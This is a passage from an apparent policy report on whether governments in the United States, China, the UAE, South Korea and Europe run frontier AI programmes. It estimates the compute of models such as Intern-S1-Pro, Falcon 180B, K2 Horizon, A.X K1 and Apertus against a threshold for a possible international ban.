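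### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

The Manhattan Project is the best historical reason for doubt. At its height it employed around 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The government spent about $2 billion on it, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until after he became president in April 1945.

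The secrecy was incomplete. As a senator, Truman led a committee on wartime spending and began to ask about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State, until the secretary of war asked him to stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Soviet spies were soon inside the project. So a government may keep a programme secret from its own public while a rival state learns a good deal about it.

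Secrecy is harder to keep today in some ways and easier in others. The wartime government could censor the press and did not have to worry about commercial satellites. It was also the only serious employer for the work, whereas an agency now has to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for staff. But Flyorov's clue would no longer work, because AI companies already keep their training methods secret and hardly anyone would find it odd if a group of researchers stopped publishing.

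### How confident an outsider can be

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is probably the best evidence about whether it has a frontier model of its own. During operations in Iran, the Pentagon gave up the model that many insiders considered the best available and turned to other companies. If it had owned a comparable model, this would have been a good time to use it. The dispute is weaker evidence about other agencies. The NSA could have a model for cyber operations that ordinary military users have never heard of, just as most commanders in 1945 had never heard of the atomic bomb.

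A secret US programme on the scale of a leading company's is unlikely, and an outsider can reasonably put the chance below 5%. A smaller programme that just meets the four criteria is harder to rule out, because its funding and its computer could both stay hidden, and perhaps 10% is fair. Both figures are judgements, not calculations. The second also depends on which training run the programme is compared with. If the largest unpublished run has already reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a programme within a factor of ten of it would occupy a machine like El Capitan for more than five months and would be harder to hide.

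Secret adaptation of company models is much more likely, and some has probably already happened. The Pentagon has the models on its classified networks and has talked about training them on classified data, and the computing would leave hardly any trace. But an agency with an adapted model still depends on a company for the next one. If a ban stopped the companies, the agency could keep using and adjusting the model it had, but it would have little of the staff or know-how to train a successor.

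## China: state laboratories and the state's hold on private companies

The Chinese government is closer to frontier AI research than the American government, because several Chinese public laboratories train general-purpose language models. They publish these models and test them against the best models from private companies. However, the laboratories now usually start from a model that a company has already trained, and their additional training uses little computing power by frontier standards.

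### The first public models

China's public laboratories started building large language models early. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit institute founded in 2018 with support from the city of Beijing and the science ministry, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the computing used to train it. BAAI appears not to have published enough detail for a good estimate.

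Wu Dao's researchers have mattered more than the model. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, helped found Zhipu, now one of China's leading AI companies. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot AI. BAAI's later models have mostly been much smaller, and the United States has put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it (The Wire China).

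Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, another state laboratory, works closely with the technology company Huawei. In 2021 the two trained PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Huawei's chips. They used only about 40 billion tokens, so the training compute was roughly

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP,

a thousandth of today's threshold for a state frontier programme. Peng Cheng trained another model of the same size in 2023, but does not appear to have released one in 2026 that competes with the companies' best.

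### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, is now the most active public developer. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes it as "almost certainly state-affiliated". Its researchers contributed to 141 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024, compared with 197 from the AI laboratory of the internet company Tencent. The Shanghai laboratory does not appear to publish what it spends on training models.

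It is also unclear how closely officials direct the research. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, said in July 2026 that academic committees set its scientific priorities and allocate its resources, and that young researchers have a larger role than before (TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026)). Scientists may therefore choose many of the projects within state-approved aims.

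The laboratory's main models belong to a series called Intern, which combines general abilities with training in science. According to the technical report *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory built the model of that name on Qwen3-235B, a language model from the private company Alibaba. The laboratory added components for images and scientific data and continued the training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. The model has 28 billion active parameters, so this extra training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

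Intern-S1-Pro followed in March 2026 with a trillion parameters. The laboratory made it by enlarging Intern-S1: it copied the model's "experts", the sections of the network that share out the tokens, and let the copies drift apart during further training. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) gives 22 billion active parameters and 6 trillion tokens for this stage, which works out at

6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

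That is about a sixtieth of the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold. But the model was built on Qwen3, which Alibaba has said it trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That earlier training took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All the stages together come to about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, and Alibaba's training accounts for three-quarters of that total.

The laboratory released a preview of the next generation, Intern-S2, in August. The main version has 397 billion parameters, the same number as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, and its technical report, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), describes a stage of "continual pre-training", so the laboratory probably started from Alibaba's model again.

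Intern-S2's training also used reinforcement learning, in batches of 8,192 responses of up to 65,536 tokens each. If every response reached that limit and 17 billion parameters were active, as in the Alibaba model, a thousand batches would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, including the computing needed to write the responses. So reinforcement learning is unlikely to have brought Intern-S2 near the threshold.

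The laboratory does original work on training methods, though. Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to write long answers one token at a time. To speed this up, the researchers had a small model draft several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. The small model's drafts normally get worse as the large model learns, so the researchers kept retraining the small model. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that this made the whole reinforcement-learning process 1.7 times as fast. The researchers also trained two specialist versions, one for reasoning and one for using tools, and then taught a single model to imitate both.

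Mathematicians have since used Intern-S2 to help prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a problem about chaotic systems open for about 30 years. Global Times' *Chinese scientists use homegrown LLM to solve world-class math problem* reports that the model searched the literature and explored possible proofs while the researchers chose the direction. The newspaper is state-run and relies on the laboratory's account, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. In late November, the laboratory's InternLM team released a far more modest model, a 9-billion-parameter voice model built on another developer's MiniCPM-o 4.5 (Yang (2026), in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*).

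### How the Intern models compare with private ones

The laboratory's own tests put Intern-S2-Preview roughly level with China's leading private models. The table gives scores out of 100 from its technical report.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.7-Code (Moonshot) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 89.8 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
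| SimpleQA-Verified (recall of facts) | 69.9 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 38.6 | 43.3 |
| SciReasoner (scientific reasoning) | 64.0 | 45.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 56.2 |
| ResearchClawBench (research projects) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 21.7 |

These results probably make the model look stronger than it is, because the laboratory chose the tests and many of them are in the sciences for which it trained the model. It reports one of its largest leads on Biology-Instructions, a test of reading genetic and protein sequences, where Intern-S2-Preview scored 56.9 and no outside model scored above 14. But that benchmark comes with its own training data, and the laboratory had used the same underlying data for Intern-S1-Pro, so a high score there is weak evidence of general ability.

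The comparison also omits Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot had already released in July and called the largest open-source model in the world (Global Times' *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026)). In the March tests, Intern-S1-Pro trailed the older Kimi-K2.5 by 74.3 to 85.0 on programming problems and by 93.1 to 96.1 on a mathematics competition. The state laboratory can improve on a company's model, particularly for science, but it has not shown that it could have produced the original.

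### State telecom companies and other public developers

Other public bodies also build on private models. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, lists models that appeared within a month on the National Supercomputing Internet, a state platform for sharing computing power and AI models. One was Atria Dawn Preview, which Shanghai AI Laboratory built on Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Another, from a project started by the Shanghai Innovation Institute, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the base for its largest version. Even the small Zidong Taichu model, whose series began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contained Alibaba's Qwen.

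The academy's most ambitious AI system is ScienceOne 100, a set of models and tools that dozens of its institutes developed together for research in fields such as particle physics and solar astronomy. The academy says it is not a chatbot (Sputnik's *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026)). It resembles the Genesis Mission's work more than a frontier laboratory's.

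The state telecom companies are different because they train some language models from scratch. China Telecom, which the central government controls, published a model called TeleChat2-115B in 2024. It had 115 billion parameters, and the company reported training it on 10 trillion tokens with Chinese chips. That gives

6 × (1.15 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

more than eight times what Shanghai AI Laboratory added to either Intern-S1 or Intern-S1-Pro. It is about a seventh of today's threshold. In 2024, however, the largest training run with a published estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so TeleChat2 was within a factor of ten of the frontier at the time. A state-owned company may therefore have met the compute criterion two years ago.

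China Telecom's latest model suggests that the company has not kept up. Xing4.0, from September 2026, has 29 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. Using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it would have required more than 2,000 trillion tokens, a hundred times the number in the earlier example of a frontier run. Its small size makes it cheap to run, which is more useful to a telecom company with many customers than being at the frontier. China Mobile has its own series, Jiutian, but there is no good public estimate of the compute used to train its newest models.

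### How the state steers private companies

China's best models come from private companies, so the state's influence over those companies matters more than its own laboratories. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this influence "state steering". Officials can approve or delay a product, offer a contract, allocate computing power or tell a company what they expect. They have less need to seize a company than American officials would, because they can get much of what they want in these ways.

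Funding is the state's most visible tool for influencing private companies. Recorded Future estimates that government "guidance funds", which combine public and private capital, invest about $16 billion a year in companies that probably work on AI. It also estimates, with low confidence, that the central government may spend several billion dollars a year on AI research. A separate national fund for the chip industry held minority stakes in at least 74 semiconductor companies by early 2023. Local governments also invest. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu.

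The state also helps provide computing power. Some cities give companies vouchers towards its cost, and the National Supercomputing Internet connects users to machines around the country. In July 2026 Sugon, a computer maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, exhibited a system with 100,000 Chinese-made chips that was already connected to the national network (HK01's *2026年世界人工智慧大會上海揭幕 國產十萬卡AI集群亮相* (2026)).

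A machine of that size could matter greatly to a state programme. HK01 reports that a Huawei system with 1,024 chips performs 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If Sugon's chips were as fast and ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, the 100,000-chip machine could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. At a fifth of that speed, it would need about ten weeks. Both estimates assume that the whole machine could be kept working on one job, which is difficult even with mature hardware and software.

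When the Chinese government steers companies' choice of chips, it can slow them down. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and since 2025 Chinese officials, aiming to build up domestic suppliers, have also discouraged them from buying some of the Nvidia chips that remain available. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips after the authorities encouraged it to, had run into persistent technical problems and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The attempt apparently caused a delay.

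Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. At many private firms the branch does little that outsiders can see, so its existence is weak evidence that officials choose the firm's research. A board seat gives the state a more direct say. In 2021 a state investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's directors.

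In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because managers held their passports. If these reports are right, the government treats private AI staff partly as a national asset, because it worries that they might reveal sensitive information abroad or not come back.

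The Cairo Review argues that a heavy-handed state takeover of AI companies could drive away engineers, slow research and damage the competition that made the companies good. It expects Beijing to consider nationalisation only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or an American breakthrough that left China dependent on uncooperative firms. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and control over the companies' computing.

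### Why public and private are hard to separate

Zhipu, for example, is legally a private company, but public money and public researchers have been involved from the start. It grew out of a public university, one of its founders led a state-backed model project, and local governments own part of it. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Atria Dawn Preview on Zhipu's model.

State laboratories and private companies also share people and responsibilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory's previous director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the AI company SenseTime. In 2023 a national standards body chose the laboratory to lead a working group on large models whose members included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the state-owned China Mobile. American companies also hire professors and advise the government, but American officials have fewer ways to press a company that refuses to cooperate. Anthropic took the Pentagon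 to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company in the same position would be much less likely to win.

Still, not every Chinese AI company is an arm of the state. The companies compete fiercely with one another, set their own prices and decide most of their research. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the leading ones are deeply involved in China's military industry, in contrast to American companies. An unnamed American official did tell Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military and intelligence services, but did not make the evidence public. Such claims are hard to judge because DeepSeek's models have open weights, so the army can download them without the company's help.

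Beijing could probably make private companies obey an international ban more easily than Washington could, because it already has a say over their computing, products and staff. That influence also means foreign inspectors could not tell who was working for the government by whether a laboratory was private or state-run, so an agreement would have to limit the training itself, whoever carried it out.

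### The dispute over a Chinese AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive field. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies its highest priority. The companies could have kept their staff and models, so the plan might have been closer to government funding of private companies than to the original Manhattan Project.

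The commission's report gave evidence of the Chinese state's broad support for AI, chips and other advanced technologies, but did not identify a central programme to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. China has had a national AI plan since 2017, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government can pursue that goal by using AI in factories and hospitals and by exporting it, without running a secret laboratory to build AGI.

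Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards AGI. They write that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close, and that the leadership has not made it a national target. Government policy focuses on getting businesses to use AI, and they see "no signs of a major investment" in an effort like the Manhattan Project.

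Their conclusion about the government is stronger than their general claim. *Intern-S1*, a paper from a state-affiliated laboratory, presents its model as a step towards AGI, so at least some publicly funded scientists are working towards it. Recorded Future judges that Beijing "almost certainly" sees leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security, although it offers more evidence of spending and espionage than of what China's leaders believe. China can have people who want to build AGI, and officials who would like them to succeed, without the government running the project.

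The five-year plan for 2026–2030 fits the view that the government wants wide adoption of AI. According to The Cairo Review's summary, the plan covers state purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, model evaluation, national monitoring and AI risk management. These measures would give officials more information and influence. They don't amount to a central project, although shared computing could later serve one. The plan is stronger evidence of general priorities than of secret work, because the government would be unlikely to announce a secret programme in a published plan.

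The public laboratories' behavior is better evidence of whether China is rushing to build AGI through the state. A government doing that would probably gather its scarce chips and best researchers in one place and keep the results to itself. China has spread its chips among many companies and institutes, and its public laboratories give away their model weights. They also depend on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu for the most expensive part of the training. By late November 2026, no convincing public evidence of a central AGI project had emerged, and Beijing had agreed to talks with Washington on AI.

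### Applying the four criteria

Shanghai AI Laboratory clearly meets the first criterion, because its Intern models answer general questions, write programs and use tools as well as doing science. There is a good case that it also meets the third, because its researchers develop their own methods for reinforcement learning and for training very large models, although they leave most of the basic training to companies.

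The government has more control over the Shanghai laboratory than it would under an arrangement like the Genesis Mission, where outside companies supply many of the models. The laboratory employs its own researchers and holds its models' weights before publishing them, and the state could presumably tell it to stop publishing. It is less clear how much of the laboratory's agenda officials set. On the available evidence, the laboratory meets most of the fourth criterion.

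Intern-S1-Pro used too little compute to count as a frontier model. Even with Alibaba's contribution included, it reached only about an eighth of the threshold, and the gap would be much wider if unpublished American runs have grown as fast as expected. Private companies are short of compute too. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, might also miss the threshold. Its V4-Pro model has 49 billion active parameters, and if DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

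The chance that China has a small secret programme is perhaps 15%, probably a little higher than in the United States, because Chinese journalists have less freedom to report on one and the government discloses less about its computers. The Sugon machine suggests that the hardware for one large run may exist. A secret programme on the scale of OpenAI's is much less likely, well below 5%, because Chinese customers own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power and a project that large would take chips from companies that already complain of having too few.

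Of the publicly known state efforts in the United States and China, Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to a state frontier programme. It has the researchers and much of the know-how, and it could get more chips if the leadership decided to take them from somebody else. For now, it depends on private companies to keep releasing models it can build on. A ban that stopped Alibaba and DeepSeek would also cut off that supply, unless the government gave the laboratory the computing power to train its own models.

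## The United Arab Emirates and South Korea: national models built within a few years

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no leading AI company when it decided to train large language models, while South Korea had several good AI companies but none at the frontier. Both countries had a large model within about a year of starting work, but keeping up with the frontier since then has been much harder.

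### Falcon

The Abu Dhabi government founded the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020 and owns it through its Advanced Technology Research Council. In April 2022 TII announced Noor, an Arabic language model with 10 billion parameters, so it had some experience when it began its Falcon series.

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give the dates. The team began writing its training software in August 2022 and started training in December. Falcon 40B, with 40 billion parameters, came out in May 2023, nine months after the start. Falcon 180B followed in September, after 13 months. It had 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, so its training compute was

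6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Analysts put the training compute of GPT-4, then the largest run with a published estimate, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times as much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month TII started on its software.

The institute rented up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips from Amazon's cloud service instead of buying a supercomputer. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, all 4,096 would have taken about twelve weeks to train Falcon 180B. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost around $17 million, which is very little for a rich state. Experiments and salaries would have added to that.

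A small team built Falcon. The Falcon paper has 14 authors, and several of them came from LightOn, a French AI company. Three of those left in 2023 to found a start-up. Much of the design also came from abroad. The team based Falcon's architecture on Google's PaLM and followed published research on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Its own contributions were mainly a very large set of filtered web text, the training software and some changes that made the model cheaper to run.

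TII called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. The institute made this judgement itself, based mostly on older tests of common sense and general knowledge. On HumanEval, a programming test, Falcon 180B solved 35% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 67%. Only 3% of Falcon's training data was code, which probably explains part of the difference.

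The institute's next models were much smaller. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 11 billion parameters trained on just over 5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of Falcon 180B's compute. In 2025 TII released Falcon-H1, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters. The institute reported training it on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly as much as Falcon 180B. There appears to be no public report of a larger TII model in 2026. The institute now competes among models small enough to run cheaply, and is a long way from the frontier.

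It is unclear why TII stopped scaling up. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE, but TII had rented its chips, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. The loss of experienced staff may have contributed, and the institute may also have decided that small models were more useful.

### The state university's K2 models

The UAE's larger language models now come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi. The government established it in 2019, and classes began in January 2021. Its president, Eric Xing, was previously a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

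The first large K2 model had 65 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that training it took about 35% less compute than training Meta's Llama 2 70B, which implies a total of about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. In May 2025 the university set up an Institute of Foundation Models with sites in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The second generation, *K2-V2* (2025), came out that December, and K2 Horizon, a family of six models, followed in September 2026 (WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026)).

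The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts with only 23 billion active at a time. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic versions of these models, gives 15 trillion tokens for the main stage of its training, so that stage took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller member of the family took more. The 32-billion-parameter model is dense, and the team trained it on about 22 trillion tokens:

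6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about a tenth more than Falcon 180B took three years earlier. The main training of all six models took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a sixth of the threshold for a state frontier programme.

MBZUAI openly borrows model designs from Chinese companies but trains the weights itself. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team copied the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and based the two largest on a DeepSeek design. It also added three components of its own, including a new form of attention (the part of a model that relates each token to the others). This approach is more independent than that of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds on Alibaba's weights.

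The university also publishes the weights, code, training logs, and the data or instructions for assembling it. Other governments could therefore use K2 Horizon and learn from it how to train a model of this size.

The UAE may soon have far more computing power on its territory. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that the country is planning an AI campus with the United States that would draw 5 gigawatts. This is almost five times the power of today's largest AI data centre. But the chips would be American, and the UAE's own researchers may get only a small share of them.

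### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest among companies to build a national foundation model, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It selected five teams, each a group of firms and universities led by one company, and planned to eliminate them in stages until two were left.

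The main rule was that teams had to train their models from scratch. They could use published methods but not another developer's weights. In the first two evaluations, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. In October 2026 the ministry and the companies were still discussing the criteria for the third evaluation.

The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, about six months after the launch. SK Telecom's A.X K1 had 519 billion parameters, which the company called the most of any Korean model (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026)). SK Telecom reported 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The companies had already been training language models for years, so the six-month timeline mostly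 reflects how quickly a government can organise existing teams.

In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver, the country's biggest internet company, had been a favourite. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports the ministry's finding that Naver had broken the main rule by fine-tuning existing foreign models. The ministry then opened an extra place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, declined to apply, and the place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up.

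Motif did very well on benchmarks but was eliminated from South Korea's national AI model project. In August, its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). It eliminated Motif because of the model's weaker results on usability and practical application, and rejected the company's objection in September.

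The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. If the ministry converted the scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four of those points. The South Korean government also wanted a model that businesses and public offices would use. If it had been trying only to reach the frontier, it probably would not have dropped its best-scoring team.

### Too few chips

The South Korean government lent each remaining team about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. Renting the second batch for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team, according to Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

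A B200 can in theory perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, a thousand of them running for six months would complete

1,000 × 0.4 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is less than a third of the threshold. This assumes that a team spent the whole six months on one run and did no experiments. The companies can add chips of their own, but the state's contribution alone could not have produced a frontier model.

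The government has reached the same conclusion. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in October that 1,000 chips per team were too few to catch up and that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic (Ahn (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Officials began to rethink the project after April 2026, when Anthropic presented its Claude Mythos model. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was unconvinced by this explanation. He pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and blamed the government's strategy.

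The contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. A separate frontier AI project is to start in March (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the project and to require matching private money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would be spent on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data. If each chip were only twice as fast as a B200, the 10,000 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The threshold will probably be several times higher by the time the chips are running.

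### Whether the lag grew

Both countries have fallen further behind the frontier in training compute. The table compares some of their models with the largest training run that had a published compute estimate when each model was released. That run was GPT-4 for the two Falcon models and Grok 4 for the others.

| Model | Work began | Model presented | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest published run was bigger by a factor of |
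|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | August 2022 | May 2023 | 2.4 × 10²³ | about 80 |
| Falcon 180B | August 2022 | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | about 5 |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | June 2025 | December 2025 | 2 × 10²⁴ | about 250 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | May 2025 | September 2026 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | about 120 |

The starting dates mark different events. Falcon's is August 2022, when the team began work on its software, A.X K1's is the launch of the contest, and K2 Horizon's is the founding of the institute. At fivefold growth a year, a fivefold gap is a lag of one year, and a 120-fold gap is a lag of about three. The true lag in 2026 is probably longer, because no estimates have been published for that year's closed models.

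The gap in compute overstates the gap in ability, because better methods let developers get more out of each operation. The Korean ministry said in August that its teams' models had moved closer to the world's best since January, and Motif's result supports this. LG released its newest model, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November after eight weeks of additional training. On LG's own tests, it is roughly level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter Chinese model, and behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (Lee Seung-woo (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*).

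South Korea's models look weaker in independent tests. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* relays a report by the Korean outlet The Elec on the Artificial Analysis scores of 2 December 2026. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14 points, SK Telecom's A.X-K2 scored 9 and an LG model scored 8, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since August, so the drop from the earlier scores doesn't mean that the Korean models got worse. It is unclear whether the LG model was LG's newest.

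Korean models do not clearly lead in Korean either. Researchers at Seoul National University found that the best foreign model beat the best Korean one in all seven areas of a Korean-language test, by 4 to 24 percentage points in the two areas with published gaps (Seo (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). But most of the Korean models in that test were older than those in the contest.

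The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave a much higher figure in early December, saying that a free public AI service due on 15 December had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones (ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026)). The government has not explained how it calculated that figure, and the service is separate from the contest and can use foreign models for up to a fifth of its work. The change in official aims is better evidence. In 2025 the target was 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Ryu now hopes to come close to China's top models, although President Lee Jae Myung still promised "world-leading performance" in his November budget speech (The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026)).

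### Who controls the models

Falcon 180B could reasonably be called a state frontier programme when it came out. It was a general-purpose model trained with compute within a factor of ten of GPT-4's, and the team did some original work on training. A government institute set the agenda and held the weights until it published them. The borrowed architecture and the reliance on outside researchers weaken the case most. Falcon 180B stopped qualifying after about three months, when Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which took about 13 times as much compute.

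K2 Horizon meets the first criterion and probably the third, but falls short of the compute threshold by a factor of twelve. A state university employs the researchers, though it isn't clear how much say the government has in their work.

South Korea's contest falls short on both compute and control. The government writes the rules and lends the chips, while the companies employ the researchers and own the models. The frontier project could give the state more influence, because the state would own shares in the developer, which might be a new company. President Lee has called the planned model a "national strategic asset", which suggests he would not leave all decisions about it to private shareholders.

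Both countries still depend on Nvidia for chips. South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, and Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, but the government's plans for large-scale training rely on American processors. South Korea is less short of researchers than the UAE, although Upstage planned to recruit scholars from Stanford and New York University.

Under a ban, neither government could count on building models this quickly again, because Falcon's team needed an American cloud company and both countries used methods that private laboratories had published. A limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP in some draft agreements would also rule out training runs as large as some they have already done, since Falcon 180B, A.X K1 and the two largest K2 Horizon runs all exceed it.

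## Europe and the United Kingdom: public models, public computers and public testing

European governments own some of the world's best scientific supercomputers, but no public body in Europe has recently trained a model near the frontier. The strongest attempt came from Switzerland, which is outside the European Union (EU). The EU is trying to get much larger computers built, mainly for companies to use. The United Kingdom has put most of its effort into studying frontier models that American companies train.

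### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put the figure at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, probably because they count some that the simple rule leaves out. By either figure, Apertus took more compute than Falcon 180B or any single K2 Horizon model, and about a seventh of the threshold for a state frontier programme. Grok 4, which came out two months earlier, took about 74 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a lag of about two years and eight months. An engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus told Swissinfo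 (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*) that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

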